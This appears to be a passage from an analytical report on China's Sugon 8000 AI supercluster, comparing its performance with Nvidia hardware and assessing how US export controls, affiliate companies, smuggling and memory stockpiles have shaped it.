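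Slow storage can also delay the accelerators. During training, thousands of them read data at once, and they regularly save the model's state so that a fault doesn't destroy days of work. Sugon's ParaStor system spreads files over many servers so the accelerators can read and write in parallel. Mao and Liang (2026), in *China's All-Domestic 100,000-Card AI Supercluster Completed*, reported that ParaStor came first in two production categories of the 2026 IO500, an international ranking of storage speed. Because the ranking uses a common test, it is better evidence than most of Sugon's performance claims. Pandaily's *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster* (2025) repeats a weaker claim, that better data handling raises accelerator use by 55 per cent, without giving the starting point.

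Hardware faults become routine at this size. If each card failed once every five years on average, the scaleX cluster would lose five or six cards a day, and a 100,000-card machine would lose about 55. Sugon uses a digital model of the cluster to locate faults and claims that the system is available 99.99 per cent of the time.

### The Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou

The Zhengzhou site grew in stages, from 30,000 cards in February 2026 to 60,000 in the spring. CNIS has 5,632 servers and therefore 45,056 cards, which would fit a machine partway through this expansion. On 10 July 2026, Sugon announced that all 100,000 cards were in operation. The machine's Chinese name adds "Dengfeng", which means reaching a summit. Some English reports call it the Dawning 8000, including *China Activates Its First Fully Domestic 100,000-Card AI Supercluster* (2026), which Alwihda Info reprinted from the *People's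 Daily*.

Mao and Liang, who write for the state news agency Xinhua, say that the chips, computing systems, storage and network all use Chinese designs, so "fully domestic" may not mean that Chinese factories made every part. When a reporter asked in October whether China had basically solved the problem of making its own hardware, Sugon vice-president Cao Zhennan replied that one couldn't call it solved (Lu, 2026, *From "Computing Fast" to "Computing Accurately and Usefully"*).

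Many computing centres run scientific computing and AI in separate sections with different chips. Sugon runs both on the same cards, which handle number formats from FP64 down to 8-bit whole numbers (INT8), according to *China's First 100,000-Card AI Supercluster Arrives* (Chen, 2026). This suits research that mixes the two. For example, scientists can train a model on a small number of precise quantum calculations, then use it to simulate how trillions of atoms in a material move. Bu Jingde, Sugon's chief engineer for high-end computing, told Lu that more than 40 per cent of the machine's applications need both scientific computing and AI.

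Sugon was planning an exascale supercomputer when the United States listed it. Seven years later, it has built a machine that is exascale on paper in the original 64-bit sense. At 30 to 32.7 teraFLOPS a card, 100,000 cards have a peak of 3.0 to 3.3 exaFLOPS at FP64. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives 2.7 exaFLOPS at FP64 and 11 at FP16 for LineShine, a new supercomputer in Shenzhen. The Sugon 8000 is slightly faster at FP64 and about four times as fast at FP16.

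### The machine in H100 equivalents

Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, is a common reference for comparing AI clusters. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) calculates a peak FP16 performance of 989 teraFLOPS for the H100 and 2,500 for the newer GB200. Converting a cluster of 100,000 Chinese cards to H100 equivalents assumes that all the cards are alike and compares only FP16 peaks.

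| Assumed speed of a Sugon card | Total for 100,000 cards | H100 equivalents | GB200 equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 488 teraFLOPS (from the scaleX total) | 48.8 exaFLOPS | 49,300 | 19,500 |
| 470 teraFLOPS (CNIS card) | 47.0 exaFLOPS | 47,500 | 18,800 |

The lower row is the better estimate because it starts from a stated precision. By that estimate, the Sugon 8000 is a serious AI machine, but small compared with the largest in the United States. Elon Musk said in July 2025 that the first batch of chips for xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis would be 550,000 Nvidia GB200s and GB300s. At 2,500 teraFLOPS each, they would equal about 1.4 million H100s, or 29 Sugon 8000s. The ratio is rough because Musk was announcing a plan, but even a quarter of those chips would have seven times the Sugon 8000's peak performance.

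Peak figures leave out much of what determines how fast a model trains. Memory bandwidth barely changes the comparison, since the BW1000 has slightly more than half of an H100's 3.35 TB/s, in line with its share of the computing speed. Low precision probably favours Nvidia, because an H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which developers increasingly use for training, and the CNIS specifications list nothing below FP16. Software and communication may matter most. The BW1000 fell far short of its rated speed on the plasma code. That result can't be used to estimate the shortfall in AI training, but 47,500 is probably closer to an upper limit than to a typical value.

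### Who uses it

Users reach the Sugon 8000 through the National Supercomputing Internet, a platform that connects computing centres. Universities, companies and individuals can use it to run jobs at these centres without owning accelerators.

When the machine opened, Sugon and its partners had optimised more than 300 applications for it, and over 70 of them had run on about 10,000 cards. Wang and Ma (2026) report in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* that more than 20 applications had run on the full system by October. The showcased results included a simulation of a rocket's exhaust on 6.8 trillion grid cells and a ten-day global weather forecast at 5-kilometre resolution that took less than an hour. If the full-system runs went as described, the network can link 100,000 cards well enough for at least some scientific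 work.

Qianlong's *Sugon 8000 Fully Booked in Its First Week* (2026), a reposted promotional article, says the machine ran at full load and handled more than 150,000 jobs a day. A hundred thousand cards supply 2.4 million card-hours a day, so the average job could have used at most 16 card-hours, such as eight cards for two hours. Most jobs must have been small, though a few big ones may have taken a large share of the time.

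No large language model has been publicly linked to the machine so far. Chen and the Qianlong article both list training large models among its uses, but neither names one, and the ten results Sugon presented in October were all scientific. Sugon has good reason to advertise a well-known model trained in Zhengzhou, so its silence is some evidence that none existed by October, although a developer might have reasons to keep its hardware private.

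### The next machine and Huawei's alternative

At the July opening, Sugon started work with a Beijing institute for AI in science on a second system of 100,000 cards, also meant for both research and large models. The launch reports don't include a location or completion date for it. Tan Guangming of the Institute of Computing Technology, which founded Sugon and so isn't an outside source, told Xinhua that machines of this size were moving from landmark projects to continuous deployment.

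Huawei, Sugon's best-known Chinese rival in this market, spreads the cards in its Atlas 950 across more racks. Tao reports that each rack holds only 64 cards, a tenth of Sugon's number, but that Huawei says it can link up to 8,192 cards as one supernode. Huawei showed 1,024 cards in Shanghai in July. Its design relies on fast links over longer distances, while Sugon's keeps distances short but is harder to cool.

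Huawei and Sugon are closer in performance per chip than per rack. Huawei lists 3.40 petaFLOPS at FP16 for a smaller server with eight Ascend 950DT chips, or 425 teraFLOPS per chip, slightly below the CNIS card. The same server reaches 6.43 petaFLOPS with 8-bit floating-point numbers and 12.48 with 4-bit ones, but Huawei gives no FP64 figure. Huawei designed its hardware for AI, especially for running trained models at low cost, while Sugon gives up some speed on AI work to serve scientists as well.

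## What the case shows about export controls on compute

Sugon had been on the Entity List for seven years when it opened its 100,000-card machine in Zhengzhou, so the listing didn't stop it from building large computers. But Sugon's record is evidence about more than one kind of control, because the American rules changed a lot in those years. The earliest rounds targeted manufacturing equipment or named companies, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to control advanced chips according to their characteristics, regardless of who in China was buying them.

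### New companies around a listed one

A listing applies to a named organisation, and its staff can leave and start another that is not listed. In December 2019, six months after the listing, Sugon vice-president Qin Xiaoning led about 200 former employees in forming Nettrix, a server maker. Asia Times wrote in 2024 that the aim was to keep access to American processors. If so, the plan worked for about five years. By the end of 2022 Nettrix had more than a hundred suppliers, including Intel, Nvidia and Broadcom, and in 2023 it was China's third-largest supplier of GPU servers.

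In August 2024, Swanson and Fu investigated the trade in restricted chips for the New York Times in *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, drawing on interviews with more than 85 officials, executives and analysts. They reported that Chinese executives had bypassed the restrictions by creating a company that became a partner of Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft. The Decoder identifies the company as Nettrix and adds that all three American companies said they complied with the law. Swanson and Fu also found that Nettrix's top executives all came from Sugon, that the two companies shared a complex in Kunshan, and that Nettrix had sold servers with Intel and Nvidia chips to Chinese organisations under US sanctions.

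Nettrix denied helping Sugon get round the sanctions, taking part in a network connected to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, or breaking any rules with its sales. The last denial could be true even if the newspaper's findings are right. Nettrix was not on the list, so American firms could sell to it. Reselling to a listed university usually requires a licence, but according to The Wire China, some Nvidia products are exempt if they are made outside the United States, fall below certain performance thresholds and contain little controlled content. Whether Nettrix's sales were exempt depends on where each server was made and what was in it.

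The ownership is less clear. Sugon told investors in February 2024 that it had business relations with Nettrix but no shareholding ties, and Nettrix had never published its list of shareholders. Asia Times found a link through Hygon. Qin, Sugon's head Li Jun and another senior Sugon figure, Nie Hua, were all partners in an investment vehicle that held 12.86 per cent of Hygon in 2022. On this basis, the article calls Li and Nie the "bosses" of Qin, which goes too far, since investing together doesn't give them control of Nettrix. Through the vehicle, Qin had a personal interest in Hygon, Sugon's chip supplier, worth about 259 million yuan in 2024.

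The US government added Nettrix to the Entity List on 25 March 2025, more than five years after the company was founded. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) also names Henan Dingxin, Suma-USI and the server manufacturer Suma. Sugon owned 30 per cent of Suma until July 2019, when it sold the stake to a firm whose legal representative was Nie. BIS wrote that all four companies had helped develop Chinese exascale supercomputers and had given Sugon "significant manufacturing capabilities". It did not mention Nettrix's purchases of American chips or its sales to sanctioned customers.

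BIS set a policy of denial for the four manufacturers. In July 2026, Sugon itself was still under the less strict presumption of denial, according to the eCFR, the official online edition of US regulations. Sugon's manufacturers therefore formally face stricter treatment than Sugon, though few license applications for any of them are likely to succeed.

By 2026 another company, Changkuai, had appeared. It dates its founding to 2023, and Nvidia lists it as a partner. The Wire China found that Changkuai runs its website under a government registration number that belongs to Hygon. Changkuai had applied for ten patents in about a year, all naming the same three inventors, whose names also appear on patents from Sugon and Nettrix. Its server marketing is almost word for word the same as Nettrix's. None of the four companies answered the magazine's questions.

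The registration number is the best evidence because it comes from an official record and is hard to explain as a coincidence. It shows a connection to Hygon, but not that Changkuai has received any Nvidia chips. Nvidia replied that any company may join its partner network and that membership "does not mean they receive products from us". That is a fair answer about deliveries, but it also means that the partner list offers little assurance about its members.

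Inspur, another server maker, has a similar group of related companies. BIS listed Inspur in 2023 and six of its subsidiaries in the same March 2025 rule as Nettrix, but it did not list Inspur's Californian subsidiary, Aivres. According to Asia Times's summary of a New York Times investigation, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, and Chinese customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba ultimately used the servers.

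### Footnote 4 and foreign-made goods

An ordinary listing also fails to cover some chips made abroad. A Taiwanese factory can make a chip on American machines without putting any American parts in it, so a rule about American content doesn't apply. A foreign direct product rule covers such chips by extending US licensing to foreign-made items that are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. Almost all advanced chip factories use such equipment.

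BIS (2022) created three versions of this rule for advanced computing, and each one affects Sugon.

| Version | What triggers it | How it applies to Sugon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity List, footnote 4 | A marked organisation is involved in the transaction | Sugon, Hygon and both of Hygon's Chengdu firms received the mark |
| Advanced computing | The item is a chip or computer above set performance limits, or goes into one, and is bound for China | Covers Sugon like any other Chinese buyer |
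| Supercomputer end use | The item is for a Chinese supercomputer | Covers parts for Sugon's larger clusters |

On 21 October 2022, BIS applied footnote 4 to 28 organisations already on the Entity List, including the National Supercomputing Center in Zhengzhou. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts rely on American technology but are made outside the United States, so conventional controls would not have limited the American contribution. Sugon's entry still carried the footnote in July 2026.

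The export controls define a supercomputer so broadly that listing Sugon by name was almost unnecessary. The definition covers any system with a peak of at least 100 petaFLOPS at 64-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). Five or six of Sugon's 640-card racks would reach that speed in a small part of that space. A foreign supplier who knew that a part was going into such a system would need a licence even if Sugon had never been listed.

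The controls affect Hygon mainly through manufacturing. Asia Times reported in 2024 that Samsung and GlobalFoundries made its x86 processors. Samsung would almost certainly have needed a US licence to continue after October 2022, so the arrangement probably dated from before then, or Hygon was still selling from stock. The rule also formally applies inside China, where a factory that uses American machines to make chips for Hygon needs US permission. The United States has little power to enforce this beyond listing the factory or cutting off its supply of new machines.

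### The affiliates rule

In September 2025 BIS tried to cover unlisted subsidiaries with a single rule. The law firm Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the affiliates rule extended restrictions to any non-US company owned 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. If a company had several listed owners, their stakes were added together. A supplier would therefore have had to check who owned its customer as well as whether the customer was on the list.

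The rule was in force for six weeks, from 29 September to 10 November 2025, and a temporary licence allowed some of the affected trade during that time. The US then suspended it for a year as part of a trade deal. According to the National Law Review, China agreed in exchange to suspend its new export controls on rare earths and to issue general licences for several other minerals. Derek Scissors had welcomed Sugon's listing in 2019 as a sign that Washington would not trade technology for purchases of commodities, but in the 2025 deal it exchanged a technology control for access to minerals. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027.

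The rule probably wouldn't have caught the companies around Sugon anyway. Sugon's known stakes were 30 per cent in Suma and about 28 per cent in Hygon, both well under half, and it reported none in Nettrix. The main links between these companies were people, factories and customers. The rule also wouldn't have covered Aivres, which is an American company. The rule is better suited to a group like Inspur, which has many wholly owned subsidiaries outside the United States.

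### Controlling the chip as well as the buyer

The Nettrix case supports controlling chips by performance. Its founders set up the new company in six months, but the US government took more than five years to list it. A performance limit works without identifying the new company, because the chip needs a licence whichever Chinese firm orders it. Exporters can also check a chip's specifications much more easily than the career histories of a customer's managers.

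Smugglers can still get chips into China. One trader told Swanson and Fu about a $103 million shipment of servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that studies illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS's figures include only the cases it could document, and the trader's deal alone was worth several times their total.

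Chinese companies can also rent the chips abroad without importing any. BIS addressed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

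Even a control on chips depends on who the customer is, which is one reason to keep controls on both chips and companies. Another is that a performance limit leaves everything below it uncontrolled. Analysts at Georgetown University estimated in 2023 that at least 27 Nvidia products needed no licence for sale in China. An Entity List entry also covers the ordinary processors, network equipment and spare parts that a cluster builder needs. Sugon's listing was probably never going to keep American technology out of China, but it made the company harder to supply. Sugon said it laid off hundreds of employees after the listing.

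### Nvidia's H200 and Beijing's block

Chinese policy also limits what Sugon's customers can buy. The United States now licenses sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, which it had controlled since 2023, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain restricted. The Wire China cites a Reuters report that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and Maginfra, a firm owned by a local government in Jinan, had obtained licences. But Beijing has blocked Chinese companies from importing the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that only a few sales had gone through.

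The H200 has the same peak computing speed as the H100, with more and faster memory. About 47,500 H200s would therefore match the Sugon 8000's peak at 16-bit precision with fewer than half as many chips. Some of the demand for Sugon's cards may come from Beijing's block on H200 imports, since Chinese customers who can't import H200s have to choose among domestic, smuggled and rented chips.

### Do the controls spur Chinese chips or keep them scarce?

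Some American executives told Swanson and Fu that the restrictions would backfire by giving Chinese competitors an edge. Nvidia went further and claimed to The Wire China that China already has "millions of domestic chips, more than enough for every military use". Nvidia has an interest in this argument because the controls cost it sales, but parts of Sugon's history support it. Before the listing, Sugon chose AMD's processors over those of China's Loongson. Since then, Sugon has replaced InfiniBand with its own network, and Hygon has grown very fast.

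Epoch AI argues that China's total remains small, using Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, as its example. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The Sugon 8000, at 47,500 H100 equivalents, equals about 5 per cent of Huawei's output for the year and roughly what Nvidia produces in 18 hours.

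Memory is currently the main limit. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before new US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the rest in 2026. It estimates that little of Huawei's production this year depends on Chinese HBM.

| Source of memory for Huawei's 2026 chips | Chips |
| --- | --- |
| Slower memory instead of HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
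| Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The Sugon 8000 probably drew on the same kind of stockpile. Epoch AI says the stockpiled Samsung memory was largely HBM2E in eight-layer stacks. Four such stacks would provide 64 GB of memory and about 1,800 GB/s of bandwidth, matching the figures for Hygon's BW1000. The machine would then contain about 400,000 stacks, or 4 per cent of the national stockpile. If so, Sugon's "fully domestic" design depends on Korean memory that Chinese firms could no longer legally import as they had before.

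Replacing that memory will be hard for Hygon. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei takes 75 per cent of the HBM from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, in 2026, and estimates that this is enough for 240,000 Huawei chips with 96 GB each. The remainder would supply only about 100,000 cards with as much memory as the BW1000, and Hygon would have to share it with every other Chinese designer, including Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu. By this rough calculation, a second Sugon 8000 would take roughly all the memory that Huawei leaves in a year.

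Chinese HBM production should grow quickly after that. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from domestic supply in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Chip manufacturing then becomes the bigger problem. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. The best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the Taiwanese process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Even under optimistic assumptions about memory, Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2030 output at 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's 2028 output.

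These forecasts could easily be wrong in detail, since they depend on factory yields and smuggling that outsiders can't observe. Huawei also looks weaker when measured by peak speed than by memory bandwidth, but even by bandwidth its forecast output in 2028 is only 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's. Huawei would remain far behind even if Epoch AI had underestimated its production several times over.

The two positions are more compatible than they sound. The first is mostly about the share of China's computing power that comes from Chinese designs, and the second is about the total. Controls can raise the share while lowering the total. Sugon fits this pattern well, since its machine uses a network and chips of Chinese design but is small by American standards. Which measure matters more depends on the use. Training the largest AI models takes as much computing power as a developer can get, so a low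 total is a serious constraint, but a weapons laboratory may need only one good machine. The Sugon 8000 is well past the exascale mark that worried BIS in 2019. For military simulation, the original reason for the listing, the controls may have delayed such a machine by several years but did not prevent it.

It is hard to say what Sugon would have built without export controls. China's state funding for computers and Hygon's work on accelerators both began before the US put Sugon on its Entity List, so the controls can't have started the effort. They may have guaranteed it customers, but demand for AI chips rose sharply worldwide after 2022, which would have helped Hygon in any case. Beijing's block on the H200 also now protects Chinese suppliers from competition that Washington has partly allowed back in. Nettrix, a company started by former Sugon staff, complicates the comparison further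 because for five years it could buy US technology that Sugon couldn't.

The second 100,000-card system, which Sugon began in July 2026, should be more informative than the first because Hygon will probably have to supply it after the stockpile of foreign memory runs out. If the system opens within a year or so with cards at least as fast as the BW1000, Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese memory production is probably too low, or there is more smuggling than Epoch AI assumes. A long delay or a switch to slower memory would be good evidence that the controls on components are working.
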